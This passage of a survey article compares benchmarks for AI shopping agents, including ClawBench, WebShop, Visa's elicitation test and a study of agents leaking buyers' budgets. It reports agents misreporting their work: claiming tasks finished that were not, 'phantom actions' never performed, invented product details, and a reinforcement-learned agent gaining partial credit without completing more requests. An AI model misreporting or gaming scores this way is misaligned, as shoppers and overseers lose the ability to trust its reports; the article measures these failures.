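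Jiang and colleagues turned recordings of people using websites into short written instructions called skills, which cover how to proceed, how to recover from common failures and what evidence shows that the task is complete. The agent received the relevant skills while it worked. On 56 shopping tasks on a self-hosted store, its success rate rose from 60.7% to 89.3%.

The skills also included navigation advice, so the improvement can't all be attributed to recovery and final checks. Across all 258 tasks on the self-hosted sites, the average number of actions fell from 31.2 to 22.7, which left fewer opportunities for error. The agent succeeded on 81.4% of tasks overall, but on only 77.5% when it had to follow the skills even if the page contradicted them.

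### ClawBench and the request that never arrives

When Ma and colleagues tested LASER on Amazon, they stopped the agent as soon as it decided to buy. ClawBench lets an agent continue through the address and payment forms on a live site and blocks only the last message to the store. Zhang and colleagues built ClawBench from 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites. Sixteen of these are shopping tasks, and the rest include food delivery, travel, job applications and office work.

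A person first completes each task and identifies the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or submit the form. During the agent's run, software checks the browser's outgoing requests. If one matches the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it, so it never reaches the store. All other traffic goes through. In the 153 human runs, the software blocked every final request and no ordinary navigation.

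The block covers only that one request, so agents still log in, change carts and sometimes create real accounts. Zhang and colleagues examined about 178,000 other requests that could have changed something on a site. They singled out 464 with words such as "checkout" or "payment" and found that none completed an irreversible action. They had excluded tasks that required a phone code or involved a payment they could not safely intercept.

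Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the eight models, 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Every model failed the same 68 tasks. Sonnet scored 62% on the 16 shopping tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 6%, completing one task. Misreading pages probably explains little of GPT-5.4's low score, since its median run had only four actions and it often quit on its own.

An AI judge, also built on Sonnet 4.6, compared each run with the human example and the contents of any blocked request. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. But the judge and the reviewers never passed the same GPT-5.4 run. Of the 153 runs, the judge passed 10, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on all 23. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers 91.5% of the time. The agreement rate for Sonnet is much more trustworthy, because the judge passed 51 runs and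 the reviewers passed 53, with 47 in common.

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs closely and sorted the causes, sometimes assigning more than one to a run.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Robot checks | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless repetition on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details | 2 |

On the skincare store Soko Glam, Sonnet had to buy a cleanser and a serum. It put both in the cart, for $46 in total, and reached the checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the street address. The store's software had already sent a request with an empty address, which matched the pattern for the final one. A test that looked only for the right kind of request would have counted this as a purchase. (Sonnet's runs cost $7.51 each on average, a noticeable addition to a $46 order.)

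Sonnet also failed to order a Big Mac and 20 McNuggets on DoorDash. It decided that "Both items are correct" and went to the checkout, but the request it triggered there lacked the cart's ID, so that request could not have placed an order. Zhang and colleagues also cite this run as a wrong-product error, because the agent chose one box of 20 instead of two boxes of 10. That label seems unfair, since the instruction asked for one 20-piece order. Comparing an agent with one person's purchase can penalise a good alternative.

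### Newer ClawBench scores

Models from 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In a paper dated July 1, Jiang and colleagues reported that Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.9% of 152 ClawBench tasks, almost the same as the original score of 33.3%. With better instructions, in the form of their written skills, the same model completed 68.4%.

ClawBench also has a second set of 130 tasks. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, an agent must pass two tests on each of these tasks. First, its final request must match the right kind of action on the right site. Then a judge checks whether the request's contents fulfil the instruction, so a food order that is correct except for the address fails. In the May 11, 2026 snapshot on NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* page, the best run passed the first test on 63 tasks (48.5%) but both tests on only 24 (18.5%). The other 39 requests could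 have become wrong orders, bookings or applications if nothing had blocked them.

These results predate the agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in the autumn, and they do not show how often those agents make mistakes.

### Changing one control at a time

On a live site, it is hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood the request or could not work a particular control. Emelyanov and colleagues designed WebPageBench to separate the two. They built six mock websites in Russian, including a marketplace, a bookshop and a grocery service, and wrote 65 tasks for them. They also made 87 variants with the same instructions and the same test of success. Most change a single control. For example, a hotel site can ask for the number of guests with plus and minus buttons, a menu or a row of buttons.

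An agent's sensitivity to a control, such as a menu, is its success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the variants with that control. Emelyanov and colleagues have not published these gaps, because their leaderboard combines originals and variants. Even a large gap might not be due to the control alone, since a new control can also change the page's layout and the number of actions a task takes.

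WebPageBench has results on whether agents know when they have finished a task. Its mock sites record each meaningful event, such as an item entering the basket, and the benchmark compares these events with the task's requirements. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported that it had finished every task, but the recorded events showed that it had finished only 59%. The same model succeeded on 80% with a different harness. Each combination of model and harness ran only once, so small differences mean little, but a 21-point difference suggests that the harness greatly affects success.

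Some agents made the opposite mistake and completed a task without reporting that they had finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the OpenHands harness, did this on 18 of the 87 tasks it completed. In a real store, an agent that doesn't realise it has ordered a monitor may order it again. The store's order history would be a safer guide than the agent's own report.

### Clicking compared with structured interfaces

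One possible remedy for misread pages is to give agents the data without the page. Steiner and colleagues tested this with *WebMall* (2025), a set of shopping tasks across four simulated stores. They compared an agent that clicked through pages with agents that used three other interfaces. With RAG, the agent queried a search engine that had already copied and indexed the stores' pages. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent called functions that each store offered, such as "search" and "add to cart". With NLWeb, the agent asked each store a question in ordinary language and received product records in a shared format.

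The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of returned products that were right) and recall (the share of right products that the agent returned). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If four products are right and the agent returns three of them plus a wrong one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The averages below cover four models from 2025.

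| Interface | All tasks | Specific product | Vague request | Cheapest product | Cart and checkout | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 291 |
| RAG | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 50 |
| MCP | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 62 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 53 |

The three structured interfaces were about five times as fast as the clicking agent and clearly better at finding a specific product. Some of that advantage may come from better search, because they searched for products by meaning, while the clicking agent depended on the stores' own search boxes. The RAG agent's index would be less reliable on live sites, where a price can change after the search engine has copied the page.

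Whether clicking or MCP worked better for cart and checkout tasks depended on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 tasks by clicking but only 11 through MCP, while GPT-5 completed 10 by clicking and 14 through MCP. Structured data did not prevent misreadings. When GPT-4.1 used MCP to search for specific products, it returned the wrong version of a product 14 times.

For vague requests, such as a compact keyboard suited to working remotely with a laptop, the interface made little difference on average, and the choice of model mattered more. GPT-4.1 found exactly the right set of products for 32% of vague requests by clicking and 11% through MCP, while GPT-5 did so for 60% and 47%.

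## Finding out what the shopper wants

An agent needs some facts that only the shopper knows, and no interface can supply them. For example, "a monitor under $400 with the highest possible resolution" is more precise than most requests, but several monitors may share the highest resolution. One may need a port that the shopper's laptop doesn't have, another may be too wide for the desk, and a third may come from a seller who charges for returns.

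The right choice depends on the hard requirement on price, the comparative preference for resolution, and unstated preferences about things like the port, the desk and the returns. Some of these unstated preferences would have been hard requirements if the shopper had thought to mention them. Others don't exist yet, because people often don't know they dislike curved screens until they see one.

A few unstated preferences can lead an agent to choose badly, however carefully it reads. If 40 monitors satisfy the request and the shopper has three unstated preferences, each of which independently rules out half of them, only five monitors suit the shopper. An agent that picks at random from the 40 has a one in eight chance of choosing well. With five such preferences, the chance falls to about 3%. Real agents should do better than that, since popular products suit many people.

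### Asking, inferring and guessing

An agent can ask what the shopper wants, infer it from a profile or purchase history, or guess. Asking takes the shopper's time and works only for preferences the shopper can put into words. Inferring takes none of the shopper's time, but a purchase history shows what someone bought, not why. A shopper who once ordered three cheap monitors for an office may want a much better one at home.

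Guessing works well when nearly all shoppers want the same thing. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask a shopper in London whether the monitor should have a British plug. Guessing works badly when preferences differ, and the shopper may not notice the guess, because an agent can present a guess or a made-up priority as part of the request.

As a rough rule, a question is worth asking if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause, exceeds the trouble of answering. Say there is a 20% chance that the shopper's laptop has only USB-C ports, and returning an incompatible monitor takes 40 minutes. Guessing then wastes eight minutes on average, while answering takes perhaps 20 seconds. It probably isn't worth asking what colour the stand should be. These numbers are hard to estimate, and the agent often has to do so before it knows what information it is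 missing.

### Visa's test of 22 models

In November 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published a test of how well models find out what a shopper needs. Each of 22 models from 12 labs attempted 15 scenarios three times, for 990 runs in all. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) lists the products as a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another agent played the shopper. Visa gave it a list of needs, and it volunteered only some of them.

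In one scenario, the shopper wants a television, mentions a brand that a relative recommended, and has a membership with an outside supplier. The recommendation isn't enough to choose a television, so the tested model has to talk with the shopper to find out the budget and several other needs, such as support for a particular video format and for gaming.

To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement in the scenario and then decide correctly whether to buy. If no product fitted, it had to buy nothing. A model that picked a perfect television without learning the budget would fail, because Visa wanted to exclude lucky guesses.

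| Group | Share passed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 57.2% |
| Runs by the best models | 82.2% |
| Runs by the worst model | 28.9% |
| Runs by the five models that uncovered the most needs | 70.2% |
| Runs by the five models that uncovered the fewest | 44.4% |
| Runs by the five most expensive models | 67.1% |
| Runs by the five cheapest models | 50.2% |
| Scenarios that a model passed on all three attempts | 34.2% |

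A week later, Visa's Taiwanese office gave a slightly lower overall figure of 56.6%, with the same best and worst scores (蘇, 2026, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*).

Models that uncovered more needs passed more often, partly because the test automatically fails any model that misses a requirement. The results from repeated attempts are more informative. A model that passed one attempt at a scenario had about a 60% chance of also passing the other two (34.2% divided by 57.2%). One good purchase is therefore limited evidence that the same agent would choose well again, even for an identical request.

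Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, which is about 23% of all runs. In some of these, the model may have bought a suitable product without uncovering every need. In the remaining failures, about 20% of all runs, the model bought nothing, which would have wasted the shopper's time but not their money.

Roberts reports that models from Google and Meta tied for the top score, each passing 37 of 45 runs. A Claude agent came third with 34 passes (76%), and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The ranking is less firm than it looks, because only three runs separate the leaders from the Claude agent.

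Visa sells payment products for shopping agents, so it benefits if businesses see trust as a problem to solve. But those products would not fix the weakness it measured. The test covered product discovery but not checkout or payment, which Visa plans to add.

### Requirements in three places

A single pass rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because it never asked about the budget or because it asked and then ignored the answer. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), researchers at the online marketplace Shopee, designed *EComAgentBench* to locate such failures. Its 662 tasks are built from real Amazon products and reviews. The agents searched a copy of the catalogue through software functions, so none of their failures came from misreading web pages.

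Each task has about ten requirements on average. Six are in the shopper's query, though sometimes only as hints. Two are in a profile that the agent must open to see. The shopper reveals the last two only if the agent asks about the right subject. The shopper is a script that looks for certain words in the question and returns a fixed answer, which makes the test repeatable. When the researchers audited well-aimed questions, only 3.7% failed to trigger the right answer.

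An agent may use its tools up to 100 times and ask up to ten questions before it recommends one product. The recommendation counts as correct if it is the product the task was built around or meets every requirement. The table includes four of the seven models.

| Model | Tasks correct | Query requirements met | Profile requirements met | Question-only requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
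| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

All seven models did worse on the hidden requirements than on those in the query. Nearly all of them opened the profile, so Du and colleagues conclude that the models had the information and failed to use it.

The models also differed greatly in how often they asked the shopper questions. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, usually near the start. Opus, Kimi and MiniMax M2.7 searched 15 to 17 times per task but asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks. Some requirements could be learned only by asking, yet Opus met almost as many of these as GPT-5.4 did.

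Opus could do this because every hidden requirement describes the same target product, so an agent that finds the product from the query alone also meets the requirements it never uncovered. EComAgentBench passes such a run, but Visa's test would fail it. The shopper still gets the right monitor, but the strategy depends on a query that already contains six of the ten requirements, and it would probably work much less well for "find me a good monitor".

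The seven models averaged 51.8% correct when the query left at most one requirement implicit, but 27.2% when it left three or more implicit. Adding explicit requirements did not cause a similar drop. A shopper may therefore get a better monitor by listing ten plain specifications than by writing "something nice for my photos".

### Profiles and changes of mind

If models struggle to use a profile they have read, giving them more personal information may not help much. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles and conversation separately and together. The researchers copied products from Taobao, their employer Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, and kept about 120 similar items in each small category, so an agent that found the right category still had to pick the right product. The agent received the instruction in one message in half of the settings, and in the rest it talked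 to a simulated shopper who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

GPT-5 had the highest overall success rate, about 33%. Success meant that the product matched the target on every required point.

| GPT-5's success rate | Instruction in one message | Vague shopper who answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 40.8% | 29.3% |
| With a profile | 36.4% | 24.1% |

Wang and colleagues moved details such as brand preferences from the instruction into the profile, so the tasks with profiles contained no less information, but the agent had to combine the two sources. Some agents ignored the profile, and others read too much into it. For instance, an agent might choose a fast gaming monitor over one with a higher resolution because the shopper once bought a gaming mouse. Agents also tended to buy after too little conversation.

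Unlike some models, Claude 4 Sonnet did better when it had to question a vague shopper. Its success rate without profiles rose from 30.3% to 38.3%. One possible reason is that the simulated shopper's answers were plainer than the original instructions, which people had deliberately written in indirect language.

These tests may also make profiles look more useful than they are. A language model drafted each profile from the product the agent was supposed to find, and people then revised it, so the profile generally pointed towards that product. A real purchase history includes gifts, supplies for abandoned hobbies and things other household members ordered.

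Shoppers also change their minds partway through. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) includes this behaviour in a test built on 3.28 million products from a large shopping platform. Its simulated customers have hard, soft and negotiable requirements, which they reveal or revise during the conversation. One asks for "something useful for my kitchen", later mentions that space is tight, rejects an appliance as too big, and then changes the budget. A session succeeds if it reaches a purchase decision that fits the customer's needs and the catalogue, and fails if the customer leaves or the agent uses 30 turns first.

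GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of sessions and GPT-4o, a much older model, in 38%. Customers left early in 10% of GPT-5's sessions and 39% of GPT-4o's. An AI judge scored parts of each conversation from 0 to 2. Clarifying questions scored an average of 1.25 in sessions that customers left early and 1.43 in the others. The gap was much larger for keeping track of what the customer had said, which averaged 0.23 and 0.98. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that customers mind more when the agent forgets what they said than when it asks poor questions.

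Yang and colleagues then built an agent that keeps a record of the customer's requirements and updates it whenever they change. It succeeded in 82% of sessions. The agent also had better catalogue search and checks against unsupported product claims, so the record may account for only part of the improvement.

### A budget for questions

People delegate shopping to save time and attention. If an agent buying a monitor asks about the port, desk, stand, panel, brand and warranty, the shopper might as well have browsed the store. But if it asks nothing, the shopper may have to return the monitor. Neither of Visa's two conditions for a pass depends on the number of questions, so a model that asks too many could still do very well on them.

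*Ask Less, Ask Better* limits the agent to *N* optional questions to the user per task, and calls this limit an interruption budget. Logins and confirmations that the service's rules require don't count toward it. Once the budget is used up, the software blocks further questions and the agent has to continue without the answers.

A limit alone treats a useful question and a pointless one as equals, so the researchers also measured what each question costs the user:

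cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

An AI judge scores each question on *r*, how easy it is to read and answer (0 to 20), and *v*, how valuable the answer should be (0 to 10). A question has a high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. Each question therefore carries a penalty of one to three units.

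"Does your laptop have an HDMI port, or only USB-C?" might score 18 for ease and 9 for value, for an effort score of 1.2. "How much is the 32-inch version?" is just as easy to read, but its value might be 0 because the agent can find the price itself, which would raise the effort score to 2.1. When annotators compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched the measure in 75% of the cases where they had a preference.

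The researchers tested eight models on simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, and on a version of the simulated store WebShop. In the WebShop tasks, a request such as "Find me milks & creams" leaves out the shopper's dietary needs, package size and price limit, and the simulated shopper reveals them only when asked.

Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward, a score for how well they completed the task. Averaged over the three limits, the reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100.

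Those percentages slightly overstate how well the budgets work, because agents would have earned some of the reward without asking anything. If they earned 35 points that way, for example, unlimited questions would have added 14.4 points and budgeted questions 9.7, so the budget would have kept only two thirds of the benefit of asking. Only one of the four settings was shopping in a store.

The choice of questions mattered as well as the number. In one version, the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and dropped it if the answer was there or the agent could look it up. This reduced the burden on the user by another 13%, with little loss of reward. For the same burden, questions from GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 added more than twice as much reward as any other model's questions. Models that asked more often did not reliably gain more from asking.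 Similarly, in EComAgentBench, GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task but gained little over Opus on the hidden requirements.

Users differ in how many questions they will tolerate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* represents this with λ, the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. If λ is three points, the HDMI question is worth asking only if it raises the expected reward by more than 3.6 points. Someone buying a $389 monitor would probably tolerate more questions than someone reordering milk, so a shopping agent should arguably be allowed to ask more when an item is more expensive or harder to return.

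### What a rich profile tells the seller

Writing a detailed profile once seems to take the shopper less effort than repeatedly answering questions, but the profile may also help the seller work out the most that the shopper would pay, according to *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026).

In one study, a buyer's agent talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns in a simulated headphone shop. The shop had five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent was given no budget, only one of six descriptions of a person, ranging from a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" to an audiophile. The researchers assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500. In the other half, the agent was given one of the same six amounts as a budget and strictly instructed to keep it secret. Another agent then read each conversation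 and estimated the most that the buyer would pay.

The estimate rose by $100 for every $100 increase in the assigned maximum when descriptions were given, a slope of 1.00, but by only $21 when budgets were secret. The estimates were off by an average of $48 with descriptions and $92 with secret budgets. Estimates can still be wrong when the slope is 1.00. For the student, the average estimate was $88 when the assigned maximum was $50.

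When the researchers removed every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, the slope fell only to 0.93. The agent's questions still revealed information about the buyer. In one conversation, the student's agent kept asking whether a better pair was worth another $40, which an audiophile's agent would have little reason to do.

Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling the agent to be discreet can't stop it from revealing how much the shopper can spend, because it reveals this by representing the shopper well. Their evidence is incomplete, because they edited existing conversations rather than giving an agent a description of the shopper and telling it to hide this information.

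The leak might also be smaller with real shoppers. The researchers assigned the maximum prices themselves to six stereotypes, but real graduate students, for example, differ in what they will pay for headphones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so all three may have shared assumptions about what an audiophile spends. The seller also used a fixed price list, so the experiment shows that information reached the seller but not that anyone paid more because of it.

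Alavi and Nozari's proposed defences include placing an anonymous intermediary between the agent and the seller, and switching between profiles. Both reduce personalisation. On an ordinary store site, an agent might avoid part of that loss by collecting the same facts about every monitor under $400 and only then applying the shopper's profile, on its own side. Visits from a student's agent and a professional photographer's agent would then look much the same to the store. But the agent would have to open more pages, and the method would fail with a seller that gives important details only in conversation.

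## How fit with a shopper's goals is measured

An agent can ask good questions and still buy the wrong monitor. Researchers test for this in very different ways. They may check whether the order went through, whether the product meets the request, whether the store sold anything better, or whether the shopper likes the result. The same purchase often passes some of these tests and fails others.

### Six verdicts on one monitor

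The shopper in the earlier example wants the highest resolution under $400, and the 4K monitor is $329 while the 5K one is $389. For simplicity, the limit applies to the listed price, before tax and delivery. Suppose this shopper, browsing alone, would have searched for "4K" and bought the $329 monitor without seeing the 5K one.

| Measure | Agent buys the $329 monitor | Agent buys the $389 monitor | What the tester has to know |
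|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Pass | Pass | Whether the store accepted the order |
| Hard requirement met | Pass | Pass | The limit and the price |
| User-optimal product bought | Fail | Pass | Every eligible monitor in the store |
| Expert checklist passed | Fail, on resolution | Pass | What a knowledgeable person would check |
| Same product as the person chose | Pass | Fail | What the person buys when shopping alone |
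| Person satisfied | Probably | Probably | The person's own rating |

The $329 monitor passes four of the six tests but fails on what the shopper wanted most. Measuring satisfaction doesn't reveal the problem, because a shopper who never sees the 5K monitor has no reason to miss it. Comparing the agent's choice with the shopper's own gives the worse choice a higher score here, because the agent matches the shopper by repeating the same poor search.

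The user-optimal product is the available product that best satisfies the shopper's requirements and preferences. In the *CAVEAT* benchmark, the optimal purchase rate is the share of runs in which an agent buys that product. This measure fits the monitor request best, but it is hard to use on a live site. The tester has to know every eligible monitor on sale at that moment, and one new listing can change which monitor is best. The tester also needs a way to rank the monitors, which is easy for resolution but much harder if the shopper also wants one that looks good on the desk.

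All six measures look only at the outcome. Visa's test also required the model to uncover the shopper's needs, so a lucky guess failed.

### WebShop and partial credit

Later shopping benchmarks still use a scoring rule from 2022 as a point of comparison. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted a score that a program could calculate without a human grader. They filled a simulated store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon, then showed crowd workers one product at a time and asked them to write a request for it. Each request contains attributes (such as "waterproof"), options (such as a colour or size) and a price limit above the product's actual price.

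When the agent buys something, the program calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type factor × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

A product earns one point for price if it is within the limit and zero otherwise. The type factor is lower when the product is the wrong kind. Without this factor, an agent told to buy butter could earn a high reward for plant-based meat, because both can be non-GMO and come in packs of two.

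Suppose a worker looks at the 5K monitor and writes a request for a 32-inch monitor with 5K resolution and a USB-C port, under $400. The request has two attributes (5K resolution and USB-C), one option (the 32-inch size) and a price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the agent buys a 32-inch 4K monitor with USB-C for $329, it matches one attribute, the option and the price. The type factor is 1, and the reward is 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

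An agent also gets 0.75 if it finds the right monitor but leaves the size on the default 27 inches, or if it buys an otherwise perfect match for $700. The shopper would probably see these as very different mistakes. The $700 purchase exceeds a hard budget limit by $300, but the budget counts for only one of the formula's four points.

The worker also had to change the request, because the formula only covers whether a listing has an attribute and has no term for "the highest possible resolution". If the request had asked only for "high resolution", buying either monitor could have earned the full reward. This tolerance is sensible for many requests. As Yao and colleagues point out, many shirts can satisfy someone who wants a red shirt, so an agent can earn the full reward without buying the product that the worker saw. But a full reward means only that the product is acceptable, even if a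 better one was available.

Yao and colleagues reported two results for each agent. The task score is the average reward multiplied by 100, and the success rate is the share of runs with a reward of exactly 1. The two can differ widely. A simple rule-based agent that pasted the whole request into the search box and bought the first result without choosing any options had a task score of 45.6 but succeeded in only 9.6% of runs. Human experts scored 82.1 and succeeded in 59.6% of runs.

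Reinforcement learning on the reward raised the task score of the researchers' agent from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. Although that drop is too small to mean much, the agent clearly gained partial credit without completing more requests. It also visited about half as many pages per run, and its score for choosing options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. These models are now very old, but the same could happen to any agent that developers train on an average of this kind.

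### Checklists written by experts

A checklist can include things a shopper would care about but didn't mention. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses shopping questions with detailed requirements, which 35 experts helped write and check. For example, a rice cooker for a family of three or four should hold about three litres. The models searched the live web and recommended products but did not buy anything.

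The researchers scored the recommendations in two ways. First, they compared the recommendations with a list of products that people had verified against every requirement, and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall. Second, an AI judge calculated the average share of requirements that the recommended products met.

| Who recommended the products | Match with the verified list (F1) | Requirements met |
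|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 22.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 57.1% |

The models' ranking depends on the measure used. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro at matching the list but met fewer requirements. It found more of the listed products (26% against 16%), though a slightly smaller share of its recommendations was on the list. A shopper who wants ten candidates might prefer GPT-5.2, while one who wants a single monitor should care more about how many recommendations are wrong.

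The experts scored only 30%, and most of their misses were probably real mistakes. Some may have been suitable products missing from the list, since nobody can list every suitable product on the web. But good alternatives would have met nearly all of the requirements, and the experts' products met only 68% of them on average. The questions were also unusually hard, because Tou and colleagues removed those that most of the tested agents answered correctly and those with more than ten suitable products.

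The judge is another source of error. It agreed with people on 81% of individual product requirements. Three different judges ranked three models in the same order, but one gave scores 11 to 13 points lower than the judge used for the main results. The ranking is therefore more reliable than a figure such as 52%.

Checklists can also cover dangers. *ShoppingComp* includes 48 questions with a hidden safety problem, such as a container that the shopper must not put in a microwave. Experts noticed the problem in 77% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 35%. If products were scored only on how well they match the request, a dangerous one could get full marks.

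### Checklists written from purchase histories

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture preferences that a product expert wouldn't know about, such as a particular shopper's distrust of brands without many reviews. A model used real Amazon purchases and reviews to write a checklist for each shopper, covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and sellers and delivery. The agents received a description of the shopper, searched the live web and returned a list of products. An AI judge then marked each product as passing or failing each checklist item, and the final score is the share of all marks that are passes.

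The best systems scored about 38%, even when the request named an exact product. With exact names, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search found the right brand and type of product 86% of the time, but its products met only 38% of the shopper's checklist. About 70% of the failures on price were products over the shopper's budget. Many links were also broken or didn't lead to a product page, and even ChatGPT Search had this problem with about a quarter of its links.

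The average doesn't show whether any recommended monitor meets all of the shopper's requirements, which matters to someone buying only one. An agent scores 60% if it recommends one monitor that meets all ten items on a checklist and another that meets two. It also scores 60% if each monitor meets six.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the checklists describe the shoppers correctly. They gave a model two products from a shopper's history, one rated high and one rated low, and asked which the shopper would prefer. The model was right 81% of the time with the checklist, compared with 54% with only the shopper's query. This is good evidence that the checklists capture real preferences, although the products and the checklist came from the same shopper's history, which may have made the task easier.

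Kappa was 0.73 between the AI judge and human reviewers, and 0.77 between two human reviewers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it avoids the problem with ClawBench's judge, whose high agreement rate for GPT-5.4 mostly reflected how rarely that model succeeded. The 38% is still hard to interpret without knowing how much of the checklist would be met by products that a shopper bought and loved. If those products would meet only half of it, 38% is much less alarming.

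### Good advice without one right product

An open-ended need has no single right answer, so *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not score recommendations by matching products. Its 169 cases come from real shopping requests, many of them vague or out of date. In one, a gift deadline has passed, everything has to fit in one bag, and nobody knows what the hospital allows. The models write a recommendation from the conversation and a stored set of product records, without visiting a store.

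Experts wrote 1,328 criteria in three groups. Core criteria cover the minimum, such as following the shopper's current requirements and not inventing facts. Excellence criteria cover useful extra help, such as explaining which purchase should come first. Safety criteria cover risks specific to the case. In the first full evaluation, three of ten models met more than 90% of the core criteria, but none met more than 45% of the excellence criteria. Averaged over three evaluations, GPT-6.1 Sol met 96% of the core criteria and 30% of the excellence criteria, while Claude Opus 5 met 89% and 40%, respectively.

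For the monitor, a reply could pass the core criteria by naming the 5K model and quoting its price correctly. To pass the excellence criteria, it might also have to explain that the 4K monitor is the better buy if the shopper's laptop can't display 5K. An agent that ordered the right monitor without explaining its choice would score poorly on excellence, even though the shopper might be delighted. The excellence score is therefore a better measure of agents that give advice than of agents that simply buy.

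Meeting every requirement also doesn't guarantee a workable purchase. Dai and colleagues found that 13% of replies that passed all the settled checks on needs and evidence still failed a check on whether the plan made sense. An agent helping someone buy a monitor, for instance, might recommend the right screen with a cable that can't carry its signal.

The criteria may be biased toward replies that lead to sales. Experts derived the underlying principles from excellent replies that had led to completed orders, and several of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping company. A reply can persuade someone to order a product that they later return, so reviews written a month after delivery might have led to different principles.

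### Checking the agent's story against the store

Shopper satisfaction and AI judges can both be misleading measures if they rely on an agent's description of what it did. A shopper who is told that the highest-resolution monitor is in the cart will probably be satisfied until the delivery arrives, even if the agent added a different one. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) therefore compares the agent's statements with the records of a simulated store.

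Before each conversation, software selects a hidden target cart from a catalogue of 10,000 products and sets when the simulated shopper will mention each item. The shopper then talks to the agent, which searches the catalogue and changes the cart through software functions. Afterwards, a program replays every successful change in sequence to reconstruct the cart at each point. It uses the schedule of when items were mentioned to avoid penalising the agent for missing items the shopper hadn't mentioned yet.

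The researchers divide the agent's factual statements into three kinds and check each one differently.

| Statement | How the researchers check it | Error rates across eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the monitor to your cart" | Look for the matching action in the log | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| "Your total is $389" | Compare it with the catalogue and the reconstructed cart | 1.1% to 4.5% |
| "It has a USB-C port" | Ask an AI judge to compare it with the product record | 5.0% to 25.2% |

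The first kind of error is a phantom action, in which the agent reports doing something it never did. Qwen3-30B, the worst agent for phantom actions, also had the lowest rate of correct carts. It ran out of turns in 63% of its trials, usually because it had done too little.

Across the eight agents, the final cart matched the target exactly in 30% to 57% of shopping trials. The cart also shows what kind of mistake an agent made. If the shopper wants one monitor and one cable, and the agent adds the cable and two monitors, recall is 100% because everything wanted is there, but precision is 67% because one of the three items is unwanted. Qwen3.5-35B had the highest recall of the eight (85%), so it would have ranked first in a test that checked only whether the wanted items were in the cart, but it also added items the shopper didn't want.

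Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde fix the correct cart in advance, so each result is clearly right or wrong. But the method doesn't suit many real requests, because it marks a different monitor as wrong even if that monitor is equally good. The simulated shopper also knows the target and sometimes revealed the exact product name after a failed search, which probably made the agents look better. All eight were small open-weight models, so their error rates are a poor guide to the agents that Meta and OpenAI now sell.

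Part of the method would still work on a live site such as Amazon. A tester can compare the actual cart with the agent's report, but can't know the ideal cart.

### Forty people and their simulated shoppers on Amazon

The measures so far compare an agent with a request, a checklist or a store's records. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared agents with particular people on Amazon's live site. They wanted to know whether simulated shoppers could stand in for customers when a company tests a store assistant, in this case Amazon's Rufus.

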